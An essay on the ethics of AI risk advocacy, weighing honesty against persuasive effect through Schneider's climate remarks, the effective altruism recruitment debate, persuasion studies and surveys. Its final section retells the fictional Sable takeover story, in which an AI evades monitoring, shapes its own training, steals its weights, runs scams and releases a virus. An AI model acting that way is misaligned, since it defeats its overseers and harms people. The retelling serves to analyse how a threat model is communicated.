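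Gabe answered by defining lying as communicating "anti-information", meaning information that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. A speaker can do this by implying things, leaving out what is relevant, or making a danger sound worse than it is. Gabe accepts that people can have good reasons to lie, for example to a murderer who asks where their friend is, and that they can lie by accident. He reserves "liar" for people who lie regularly.

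Commenters raised awkward cases. One challenged him to list the five political opinions that would get him into the most trouble with his family, friends or employer. Another asked about professional secrets that affect a person's beliefs but that the person has no right to reveal. A third asked whether the speaker or the listener has to be able to predict the effect. Nobody could lie by accident if it were the speaker, and a listener who could predict the effect would discount what she heard and not end up more wrong.

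The two halves of Gabe's definition can also conflict when an example is tailored to its audience. Suppose a listener thinks there is almost no chance that an AI could defeat humanity, and the true chance is high. A pandemic example may make her beliefs about the world much more accurate and her beliefs about the speaker somewhat less accurate. Gabe's definition counts this as a lie because of the second effect, even if the first was far larger and mattered far more to her. Saul's definition doesn't, because the speaker said nothing he believed to be false. Saul's usage is better for sorting the cases, but a speaker can easily apply Gabe's test to himself before a talk by asking what his listeners will probably believe about him afterwards and whether it will be true.

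Knowing that an example is literally true doesn't settle much about whether it misleads. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful Than One Might Initially Think* argues that people seldom need to tell an outright lie, but always choose their words partly for some purpose other than informing the listener, such as looking good. An advocate who never lies can still choose among many true statements for such purposes.

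In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Yudkowsky proposed that people should be at least as honest as an ordinary, highly honest person, and absolutely honest about when they would lie or mislead. An advocate who follows this rule needn't state all his beliefs in every talk. But if somebody asks, "Would you give me an example you thought unlikely, because I'd believe it?", he has to answer truthfully. When Yudkowsky told readers that he had chosen the burning of GPUs as an example he could disown, he did more than the rule requires, since nobody had asked. The rule does little for newcomers, who don't know there is anything to ask about.

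### Schneider and climate change

Climate scientists had much the same argument in the late 1980s. In the summer of 1988, newspapers and television linked a severe drought and heatwave in the United States to the greenhouse effect. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider (1988) was pleased that the public had finally noticed the problem, but worried that the reporting contained very little science. He thought that if the next summer was cold and wet, researchers might lose the public's interest and some of their credibility.

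He told his colleagues that they were in a "double ethical bind". They had to include caveats to stay loyal to the scientific method, but they also wanted to prevent harm, and for that they had to state their values openly and then promote them, which in practice meant getting on television. A twenty-second item could reach 50 million people but left no time for caveats.

Schneider's solution was to compare the climate to dice. The greenhouse effect replaces some of the cold faces with warm ones. Nobody can tell from one hot summer whether the climate has changed, just as nobody can tell from one throw whether dice are loaded. The comparison is easy to follow, and it includes the uncertainty that television usually left out.

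He described the bind again in an October 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, and this version made him notorious. He said that scientists who wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change needed public support, and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have." He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

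Schneider's opponents quoted the remark for years, usually without the ending. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) compares the full text with a Detroit News editorial that left out his promise to tell the whole truth, including all the doubts. In March 1996, the economist Julian Simon went further in the American Physical Society's newsletter, quoting Schneider as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor about the error after the issue was printed.

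Schneider replied that he had been complaining about soundbites, not recommending exaggeration. He said his critics also left out his two remedies. One was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. The other was to publish at every length, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats.

Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) calls Schneider's full statement unexceptional, which is a little generous. "So we have to" sounds like advice, and a speaker who balances honesty against effectiveness is presumably prepared to give up some of each. The best evidence for Schneider's explanation is his 1988 editorial, which he wrote before anyone had attacked him and which already contains the dice metaphor and the demand for openness about values. But in the same editorial he asks only that metaphors not do "too much damage"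 to the science, so he accepted that they would do some.

In *Stephen Schneider and the "Double Ethical Bind" of Climate Change Communication*, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) objects that scientists face the bind only when they try to influence the public and policy, not when they explain their latest findings to a journalist. She also suspects that Schneider used metaphors more to win political support than to help the public understand. Nearly everyone who warns about AI wants to change policy, so her objection doesn't exempt them from the bind.

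Schneider simplified a mechanism he believed in, and his dice metaphor describes the same warming as his technical papers. A speaker who expects nanotechnology but talks about a virus has replaced the mechanism. The closest equivalent to Schneider's dice would be a plain description of what the speaker expects, such as "it will invent something we have no defence against, as muskets were to people who had never seen a gun". Schneider's other remedy, providing a longer version, is easier to copy, and advocates with a website already do so. But a listener who looks up the longer version should find more detail about the example she heard, and if she finds a different example, the speaker should explain why.

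### His main reason, or only a good one?

A speaker who says and implies nothing false may still withhold the reason that convinced him. In a debate about religion in politics, the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished two demands that might apply here. Under the weaker one, a citizen who wants a law that restricts other people must have an adequate secular reason for it and be willing to offer it. Under the stronger one, that reason must also motivate him. A campaigner who wants to halt AI development could meet the weaker demand with the pandemic example if he thinks it makes an adequate case. He would meet the stronger one only if the example were also part of why he wants the halt.

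Rawls rejects the objection that people should always present what they think are the true grounds of their views. He wants public arguments to rest on reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept and on "ascertainable evidence and facts open to public view". This standard rather favours the pandemic example, since historians and epidemiologists can tell a legislator a great deal about past pandemics.

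But Rawls also expects people to believe sincerely that the reasons they offer are sufficient. Schwartzman, like several other philosophers, has defended a requirement of this kind, in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011). A speaker who privately thinks the pandemic story doesn't work without robots can't honestly offer it as sufficient, even if he is certain of the conclusion on other grounds.

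Yudkowsky's *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008) is relevant to the stronger demand. People who disliked his ideas about superintelligence sometimes told him that they had no reason to listen to somebody without a PhD. He doubted that they would change their minds if he got one. He advised people in a disagreement to check whether the objection they had given was their real reason for disagreeing, because otherwise they would spend their time on something that made no difference. The advice also applies to arguments for a belief, so a speaker whose confidence doesn't depend on the pandemic example ought to say so before a listener tries to refute it.

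Defenders of tailoring can answer that she had said there was no way an AI could defeat humanity, and one way is enough to prove her wrong. If someone claims that every odd number above 1 is prime, a mathematician can reply "9", and it doesn't matter whether 9 was the first counterexample that came to mind or a personal favorite. On this view, the speaker's confidence and private expectations are irrelevant, because she wasn't asking about them. The listener can also test much of the pandemic example against things she already knows, whereas for nanotechnology she would have to take his word. So a tailored example may leave her less dependent on him, which people who worry about manipulation should welcome.

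The trouble with this defence is that nobody can check what a superintelligence could do with a virus the way anyone can check that 9 is three times three. The listener still relies on the speaker's judgement for the hardest steps, so it matters to her how he chose his example. If he picks examples by asking what she will accept, he will probably find one that convinces her whether or not it would work. Unlike with a counterexample in mathematics, she will also use it to guess how fast the disaster would come and what might prevent it.

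The defence is good enough when a listener only wants to know whether the thing is possible and can judge the example for herself. It is much weaker when she trusts the advocate and will vote on a bill on that basis. He can still use the pandemic example then, as long as he adds something like, "I actually expect something faster, which we'd have less chance of stopping." This takes a few seconds and corrects what she would otherwise infer about his views. If she asks what the faster thing is, he will have to talk about nanotechnology.

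## What happens to trust when listeners learn what the speaker really expects?

The listener may never ask what the faster thing is. She may leave the briefing worried about an AI that makes viruses, then learn a month later that the speaker has written about self-copying machines and wants governments to halt AI research worldwide. Although nothing he told her was false, she still has to decide whether he was candid with her and how much to trust everything else he said.

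### How agreement turns into suspicion

Advocates have been accused of something like a bait and switch, in which a shop advertises a cheap television to get people through the door and then pushes an expensive one. A speaker wins a listener's agreement with a modest example, such as a pandemic. She later discovers that his threat model is much stranger than she thought, or that he wants much more from her than she agreed to. She concludes that he left this out because he knew she would have refused. She also reconsiders the rest of the talk, because if he picked the pandemic for its effect on her, he may have picked his statistics and expert quotations the same way. She can't check them all, so she believes all of them a little less.

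Her inference about his motive is the weakest part of this. He may have run out of time, or thought the mechanism made no difference. But she doesn't know his reasons, and the unflattering explanation fits what she does know just as well.

What she discovers also matters. If she learns only that he expects a different mechanism, he is still warning her about the same danger and may still want the same remedy. But if he has been counting her as a supporter of a worldwide halt because she agreed to better virus surveillance, he has treated her agreement to one policy as agreement to another. She would have a fair grievance even if she later came to favour the halt.

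### Malaria nets and "the actual plot"

The best-documented accusation of this kind concerns effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. It first became widely known for recommending charities that help the world's poor, for instance by handing out malaria nets. In 2024 the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* that the movement used these charities to draw people in, while its leaders had cared mainly about existential risk from AI all along. She draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who describes one message for the public and new recruits and another for the core members.

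Much of Weiss-Blatt's evidence consists of quotations from members of the effective altruism movement. In 2011 an influential member told a high-school student that a careers organisation in the movement was right to talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he valued the rest of effective altruism only for bringing people to "the actual plot". In 2015 he said that only "sending money to Africa" could be the movement's public face, and that including AI was "just shooting yourself in the foot". The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports charities that work on AI risk, agreed that year that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Rob Bensinger of MIRI was less sure. He thought that a movement choosing its public face for effect would talk more about causes between malaria nets and AI, such as biosecurity.

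Yudkowsky, who is best known for using nanotechnology as an example of AI risk, once advised a movement to tailor its introductions. He had been publishing his own views for years, so he was not hiding them.

Some recruits noticed the gap and disliked it. Jan Kulveit joined in 2016, looked into what the core members thought, and found that most of them put the far future and AI first. He was happy with that conclusion but uneasy that the public material was so different, and said that "with some exaggeration" it resembled a conspiracy or a church. Sam Hilton, who had worked on building the community, recalled feeling that a career coach had "a hidden agenda" to push AI work. Kulveit's reaction is more telling because he agreed with the view he discovered.

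Weiss-Blatt's quotations show that several influential people chose the public message for its appeal while hoping that recruits would move on to other causes. This is weaker than her conclusion that the founders planned from the first day to mislead donors. The quotations come from posts on forums that anyone could read, and donations for malaria nets did buy malaria nets. William MacAskill, one of the founders, observed in 2012 that newcomers often start with poverty and come to find the arguments about existential risk convincing, which would also happen if the arguments were good. The forecaster Eli Lifland confirmed the gap between the public message and the movement's priorities in a comment on Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023). He said surveys suggested that most leaders and highly engaged members ranked causes concerned with the far future or global catastrophe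 first, and that more of them chose existential risk, mainly from AI, than anything else.

The essayist Freddie deBoer calls the movement "a shell game" for a different reason. He argues that everybody approves of doing good, so only its strange causes set effective altruism apart, and these gain respectability from being grouped with the ordinary ones. Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* that very few people give away a fixed share of their income and think hard about where it should go. He says that those who do the calculations are drawn towards existential risk under many assumptions. He adds that the people he meets who wish the movement would stick to mosquito nets are almost never donating to mosquito nets themselves. On this account, newcomers arrive at an unexpected cause by following a method, and nobody has switched causes on them. This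 is a good answer for newcomers who heard at the start where the method tends to lead.

A 2019 guide for members who introduce others to the movement advised them to mention a range of causes early, even if they spent most of the conversation on one. It warned that somebody who came for evidence-based work on poverty might otherwise "feel misled" at an event about speculative research. An advocate who uses a pandemic example could do the same in a sentence and then return to the pandemic.

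### The accusations of 2026

In September 2026, after the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down together, critics shifted their focus from AI risk advocates' strange causes to their large demands. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* claims that people who warn about AI posed as "mere neutral experts" while "quietly advancing a hyper political project" to decide who may build it. The article infers their aims from their demands rather than from the examples they choose. Its claim of secrecy is hard to sustain, because Amodei published his proposal under his own name, and the article itself acknowledges that Sam Altman of OpenAI spent years advocating an international regulator.

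A second article, Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, grants that most of these people are "genuinely sincere" about the danger. The writer thinks they want control because they believe only they can be trusted with it. Advocates who prove their sincerity to such a critic are proving something the critic already accepts.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying the accusations for reasons of their own. He concedes that well-funded groups are also trying hard to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. He may be right about the accusers' motives, but that would not clear the people they accuse.

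In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) addresses three motives that cynics attribute to AI companies: making the product sound powerful, drawing attention away from present harms, and getting governments to shut out competitors. He points out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more.

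Old statements are useful evidence about motive, because a speaker can't have made them for a benefit he did not yet foresee. They also count in Yudkowsky's favor, since he had drafted his nanotechnology scenario by 2006. This kind of evidence is much less useful for judging an advocate who has no such record, or whose earliest statements describe a different threat from the one he now describes on television.

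Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They also accuse prominent figures in Silicon Valley and academia of "strategic opportunism" in promoting alarming claims. The review is evidence about the quality of the papers, but it can't show what entrepreneurs privately believe. The people accused also include Marc Andreessen, an investor whom they themselves describe as an accelerationist.

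None of these accusers complains that an advocate said "pandemic" while expecting nanotechnology. Torres, by contrast, dismissed AI risk over diamondoid bacteria, a strange mechanism that Yudkowsky had stated openly.

### "You're missing the point"

Some people who take AI risk seriously have nearly the opposite complaint. When they ask exactly how an AI would kill everyone, somebody suggests nanobots. If they explain why nanobots seem implausible, the reply is that they have missed the point, because anyone can be sure that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would beat an amateur, even without knowing his moves in advance. Later somebody offers another scenario, and the same thing happens. They would like advocates to work out which routes are most plausible, so that people can block those first.

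The chess comparison assumes that superior thinking is enough to win. That holds in chess, where everyone accepts the rules and has seen Carlsen win, but the sceptic doubts whether it holds in a world of factories, laboratories and delivery times. A concrete scenario was supposed to answer that doubt, which it can't do if the advocate withdraws it whenever someone examines it.

An advocate may have good reasons for moving on from an example. He may have offered the nanobots as one route among many, and some advocates won't discuss better ones because they don't want the ideas to spread, including into AI training data. But a critic can't distinguish this from evasion unless he knows beforehand what the example was for.

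The same speaker can easily attract both complaints. He tells a legislator about a pandemic and a chemist about nanotechnology, and keeps the same conclusion when either objects. The legislator who finds out feels tricked, and the chemist thinks no argument could count against his conclusion. Both have noticed that his examples are only loosely connected to what he believes.

### What one discovery should cost

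Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener is 80% sure a speaker is sincere. She thinks a sincere speaker would switch examples without telling her 20% of the time, and a manipulative one 70% of the time. If she discovers such a switch, her confidence that he is sincere should fall to (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7), which is 0.16 / 0.30, or about 53%.

The loss of trust also affects claims unrelated to the example. Suppose she thinks a factual claim is 90% likely to be true if a sincere speaker vouches for it and 50% likely if a manipulative one does. Before the discovery, when she was 80% confident that he was sincere, she should have given his claims about chip factories or laboratory security an 82% chance of being true (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). Afterwards, with her confidence at 53%, she should give them about 71%. A second undisclosed switch would lower her confidence in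 his sincerity to about 25% if she treated it as independent evidence. She probably shouldn't give it full weight, because a sincere person who simplifies once is likely to do it again.

Now suppose he tells her at the start, "I expect something else, but let me use a pandemic." To be pessimistic about disclosure, assume that manipulative speakers always tailor their examples, hiding the tailoring 70% of the time and admitting it 30% of the time. Sincere speakers hide it 20% of the time, admit it 20% of the time, and otherwise give the example they really expect. After he admits it, her confidence that he is sincere should be (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 73%. That is a drop of 7 percentage points, compared with 27 if he hides the tailoring and she finds out, even though we assumed that manipulative speakers are more likely than sincere ones to admit it. If both were equally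 likely to admit it, her confidence would not drop at all.

An advocate who uses an example that differs from what he really expects can keep a listener's trust by telling her so at the start. Manipulators mostly gain by hiding the difference, so hiding it is a sign of manipulation. Telling her helps much less after she has found out for herself, because both honest and manipulative speakers would admit it once caught.

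How much trust a listener loses depends heavily on what she thinks is normal. If she believes that sincere speakers switch examples without saying so 60% of the time, because everyone simplifies for beginners, discovering a switch lowers her confidence that the speaker is sincere only from 80% to 77%. People who have spent years among advocates may think this way and underestimate how strongly a newcomer will react.

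An advocate might also reply that few listeners will ever find out, but those who do are mostly the ones who read further, and they include the future staff, donors and journalists. Suppose a pandemic example convinces 300 people in an audience of 1,000, while nanotechnology, the example he believes in, convinces 100. If a tenth of the 300 discover the switch and he loses all of them, he still has 270, so a simple head count favours the pandemic example. However, in 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism, as quoted by Techdirt, said that getting a few people "all the way through the funnel" mattered more than moving everyone one step. An organisation with that priority should worry most about the 30 he lost.

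### What persuasion experiments suggest

Psychologists have studied parts of this problem for decades, using messages unrelated to AI, and not all of their results favour disclosure.

Petty and Cacioppo (1979), in *Effects of Forewarning of Persuasive Intent*, played students a recorded argument for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam. They told some students beforehand that the recording was meant to persuade them. Among students who thought the exam might affect them personally, the warning prompted more objections and made the argument less effective. An advocate who says "I chose this example because you'll find it believable" gives the same kind of warning, and the legislators and parents with most at stake may be the ones who resist. They may still trust the advocate but agree less with the argument.

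O'Keefe (1999), in *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, pooled about a hundred comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages. Speakers who raised objections and answered them seemed more credible than speakers who ignored them, and were slightly more persuasive. Outside advertising, speakers who raised objections without answering them were slightly less persuasive than those who never mentioned them. These findings support raising and answering objections in an argument about nanotechnology, but not merely remarking that many chemists disagree.

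In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) report six studies of arguments fitted to an audience's values. Such arguments can work, as when conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading an argument that presented gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans. The studies measured readers' views of the policy but not their views of a writer whose own reasons turned out to be entirely different, so they leave open whether that discovery would undo the gain in support.

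A speaker who mentions both mechanisms also risks weakening the argument. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) found that people would pay around $240 for a music player with a case, but only around $180 when the package also included a free song. People assembling such packages expected the extra item to help, apparently because they added up the items' values while buyers averaged them. In an earlier calculation, adding nanotechnology to three other routes raised a listener's total from 57% to 59%. If she averages instead, an example she finds silly will lower her opinion of the whole argument.

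Detail has the opposite effect, but through a mistake in judging probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The first event includes the second, so it must be at least as likely, yet the typical estimate was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for the flood with an earthquake. A detailed pandemic story may convince people through the same mistake. An advocate who names a laboratory to take advantage of this mistake has another motive he would not want his audience to discover.

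### Tests of AI risk messages

Researchers have started to test warnings about AI directly. The largest study examined the familiar criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

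The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also found a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but this was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. Concern about immediate harms stayed higher than concern about existential harm throughout. The headlines may have distracted people from immediate harms in the second experiment, where ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but the third experiment did not reproduce this result.

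This is good evidence against the distraction criticism, at least for a single reading, but it has little bearing on trust. Participants saw headlines rather than a speaker with his own views, and nobody later told them that the writer expected something else. Hoes and Gilardi also did not compare different ways of dying.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which warnings would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 people in the United States. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last.

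The method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. Each theme also had only three messages. One badly received message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for the mental health theme, which was about zero without it, and the wording of the three existential messages may have affected their theme's score as much. The score for weapons of mass destruction is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a means of killing, but it compares that theme with other themes, not two mechanisms for the same rogue AI.

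Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by saying that people have no memory of anything like "being disassembled at a molecular level by swarms of nanomachines", so they can't relate it to their own lives. Advocates of familiar examples would agree. But the researchers accept that they have no direct experimental evidence for this psychological explanation in the case of AI, and they did not include a pandemic that most adults remember among their themes.

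Their recommendation would worry Weiss-Blatt. They want campaigners to mobilise people over jobs, children and relationships, then use that pressure to win audits, safety tests and liability rules that would also guard against catastrophe. A parent who joins because she is worried about chatbots would get a measure that protects her child, so this is fairer than making a promise nobody intends to keep. It still uses her support for a purpose she may not know about. The authors have published the plan, as effective altruists once published theirs on forums, but did not test how supporters would feel on reading it.

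A public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 provided a more direct test of blunt speech. Soares gave a 13-minute talk making the case that AI threatens human extinction, followed by about 35 minutes of conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and then audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third raised their estimates and 7% lowered them. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

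So frank warnings need not drive newcomers away, at least not those who chose to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, but only half completed both surveys, and the rest may have reacted differently. There was no control group, and the speaker, Soares, was one of the study's two authors. The surveys measured people's confidence in their own estimates, which also rose, but not their trust in Soares. Everyone heard the same talk, so the study can't show which mechanism would have worked best.

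*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions, read a packet of articles and answered again. Four kinds of packet described one of two types of AI system in language that either did or did not make it sound human. The researchers included a fifth kind, labelled "Doomsday", which emphasised severe risks to society, to check that a single reading session could shift opinions at all. The design compares alarming material with calmer material, but does not compare one alarming mechanism with another.

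Experts can be new to these arguments too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as their own survival. An advocate who assumes that a technical audience already knows his threat model will often be wrong, and those listeners can later feel misled, just as a legislator can.

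No study here compares different ways AI might kill people, and in none do listeners learn afterwards what the speaker really expected. Bushnaq's impression from fewer than ten conversations is still about the best evidence available on whether a pandemic example persuades people better than a nanotechnology one.

### A convenient belief

Without such evidence, advocates rely on their own sense of what works. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander contrasts MIRI, which wants an immediate ban, with the larger group, including himself, that favours gradual measures. Each side believes its own position and says it doesn't want to change its message for public relations. "But both sides, coincidentally, think that their message is better PR," he writes. The moderates think caution keeps them on good terms with industry and government, while MIRI thinks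 the public is tired of cautious language.

Alexander is writing about moderate and absolute messages, but the same suspicion applies to people who argue about mechanisms. It is convenient for them to believe that what they want to say is also what works, because then they never have to choose between honesty and effect. A more innocent explanation is that people tend to join the camp whose message persuaded them, and then assume that it will persuade others. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect the AI safety community of making this assumption, since its members responded to early warnings of mortal danger and find it hard to imagine that most people would not.

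An advocate's confidence that his preferred example works is poor evidence that it does. He would be more believable if he said that the example loses him listeners and that he uses it anyway. Few people admit this, and what happened to Schneider after his *Discover* interview will discourage others from doing so.

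## How did If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies choose its example?

Yudkowsky and Soares had to choose an example for a very large audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They themselves expected nanotechnology or something at least as powerful. The middle of the book is a story about how an AI might kill everyone. Much of the story is about hacking, fraud and a virus, and nanotechnology appears only in its last chapter, when the AI has more or less won.

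### The story of Sable

The book's story takes up three chapters, which SuperSummary's study guide recounts in detail. In the near future, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve famous math problems. Sable spends part of the night working out better ways of thinking, and its reasoning changes so much that Galvanic's monitoring systems can no longer reliably tell when it is thinking about escape. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so it repeats certain thoughts while it does the math, and the training strengthens those thoughts in all its later copies. Galvanic is pleased with the results and releases Sable to corporate customers.

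The copies on the customers' networks start to coordinate. They steal the eight terabytes of numbers that make up Sable, get hold of 2,000 chips and run a copy that nobody is watching. Over the next five months Sable earns money as a remote freelancer, runs scams, befriends lonely people, gains access to biological laboratories and sabotages rival AI companies. It can't reach some military AI projects because their networks aren't connected to the internet, so it looks for a way to weaken human control without destroying the power stations and data centres it still needs.

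Sable settles on a virus that will let it choose whom to save. The virus escapes from an institute in San Francisco, and a researcher there takes the blame. Infected people have what seems like a mild cold and develop cancer about a month later. Existing drugs work on only eight of the twelve types. A public version of Sable can design a cure for one patient by studying that person's genome for an hour, so humanity turns over every GPU in the world to it. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the population has died, which would be about 830 million people today. With too few workers left, nobody resists automation anymore. The cancers come back, and factories build humanoid robots to replace the dead.

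Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to make itself smarter without changing its goals, and it soon becomes a superintelligence. It spends about a week developing factories a few nanometres across. These lead to machines as strong as diamond that build copies of themselves from common elements in the air, perhaps once an hour. At that rate, one machine would become almost 17 million in a day. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would probably kill the remaining people deliberately. If it didn't, they would die when heat from its fusion reactors boiled the oceans, or when its solar collectors destroyed the crops or blocked out the Sun.

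### Familiar ways to win, unfamiliar ways to kill

Before its breakthrough, Sable relies almost entirely on things that have counterparts in the news: hacking, blackmail, bribery, a laboratory leak, a pandemic and humanoid robots. The virus is fictional, but anyone who remembers 2020 can easily imagine the rest of the outbreak.

The last chapter uses the kind of technology the authors have expected all along. It is close to Yudkowsky's 2008 sketch and also gives the AI a week to develop its molecular machines. But the AI in the 2008 sketch began that week with only an internet connection and a few emails, while Sable begins it with robots, factories and much of the world's computing power.

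This explains an apparent contradiction with the book's online supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares say that they deliberately left nanotechnology out of the takeover. Sable takes control with the virus and the robots, but the virus doesn't kill everyone, and the extinction depends on the later technology. Yudkowsky and Soares used the pandemic only for the step that sceptics are most likely to dispute, which is whether an AI could win at all, and then described what they expect to happen after that.

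The virus also avoids Yudkowsky's December 2023 objection to pandemic stories, because Sable keeps the workers it needs until robots can replace them, much as in Bushnaq's version. This meets the infrastructure requirement but gives up the surprise attack, since people have about three years in which they might notice what is happening.

### The reasons the authors give

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer eight questions about the story, listed in the index to *Part II*. None of the questions is about why they chose a pandemic.

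*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that its story "isn't a prediction". *Resources for Part II* explains that each choice in a story may seem plausible in isolation, but a few choices are enough to make the whole path very unlikely. It argues that the outcome is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it. The story therefore gives its AI, Sable, several options where possible. For example, Sable might steal its own files by exploiting corporate spies, by hacking, or by hiding data in ordinary file transfers.

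Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has to get past ten obstacles, and that each way past an obstacle has a 50% chance of working. With one way past each obstacle, the AI gets past all ten about one time in a thousand. With three independent ways past each, its chance rises to about 26%, and with six, to about 85%. Any particular path remains very unlikely. But these figures assume that the options fail independently, and Sable would lose them all at once if Galvanic's engineers caught it plotting on the first night.

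*Why did you pick this setup?* says the example was chosen "because it's plausible and easy to write." The authors are unsure how soon such events might happen, and they set the story in the near future because a later date would have meant inventing more details. They think ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than one, but they had no room for them. They sketch three other ways the story could begin. In one, somebody finds a better way for AIs to learn or remember. In another, progress stalls for years until researchers discover a new method. In the third, AI spreads gradually through the economy until one day the AIs could push people aside if they tried. The authors suggest that readers who aren't persuaded write their own detailed story, and say that their case rests on the arguments in Part I.

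*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives believability as a reason for some of its choices. The book predicts that the real future will be full of odd details that would "strain credulity" in a story, and compares describing that future to explaining social media to people in 1925, most of whom had never listened to a radio. It calls its own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

Yudkowsky and Soares also say openly, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped from the start of the first chapter to the last chapter. They consider this entirely plausible, but thought readers would find a story that fast harder to believe. They point out that real events can happen without sounding plausible.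 For example, xAI won a US Defense Department contract while its chatbot Grok was calling itself Hitler, which they say people probably wouldn't have accepted in a novel. They tried to keep the story "sounding plausible", while also keeping it fairly plausible in fact.

If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes a slow takeover partly for the sake of its readers, since a sudden jump would have removed the pandemic chapter. The book doesn't say that the virus was chosen for the same reason, and the plot supplies a different one. Sable needs a weapon that leaves buildings and machines intact and lets it decide who survives. A disease with individually designed cures does this much better than a nuclear war would.

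The ending has a different justification. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "our actual best guess according to what's physically possible", so the strangest chapter is the one they stand behind most firmly. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they list the speculative technologies it mentions:

- artificial versions of the ribosomes that make proteins in living cells, which they class as molecular nanotechnology
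- ways of extracting hydrogen from stars
- botulinum toxin, which they suggest tiny drones could deliver
- the use of boiling oceans as a coolant
- computers the size of stars
- quantum computers

Some of these examples are much less speculative than others. Botulinum toxin is a known poison, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that drones the size of small insects already exist. They don't claim to know which devices a superintelligence would build. They are more confident that it would get close to the limits of physics, and say that exactly how close doesn't matter.

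The authors argue in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that better laboratory security is not the remedy, although a pandemic story could easily persuade a reader that it is. Even if American laboratories had to check every DNA order, they write, a laboratory elsewhere might ignore the danger for a high enough price. They also suggest that a clever enough AI might find a way past the checks. If people somehow secured all the laboratories and the internet, a superintelligence might start a religion, or buy robots and use them to build a secret laboratory. They think it would most likely find a route nobody can foresee.

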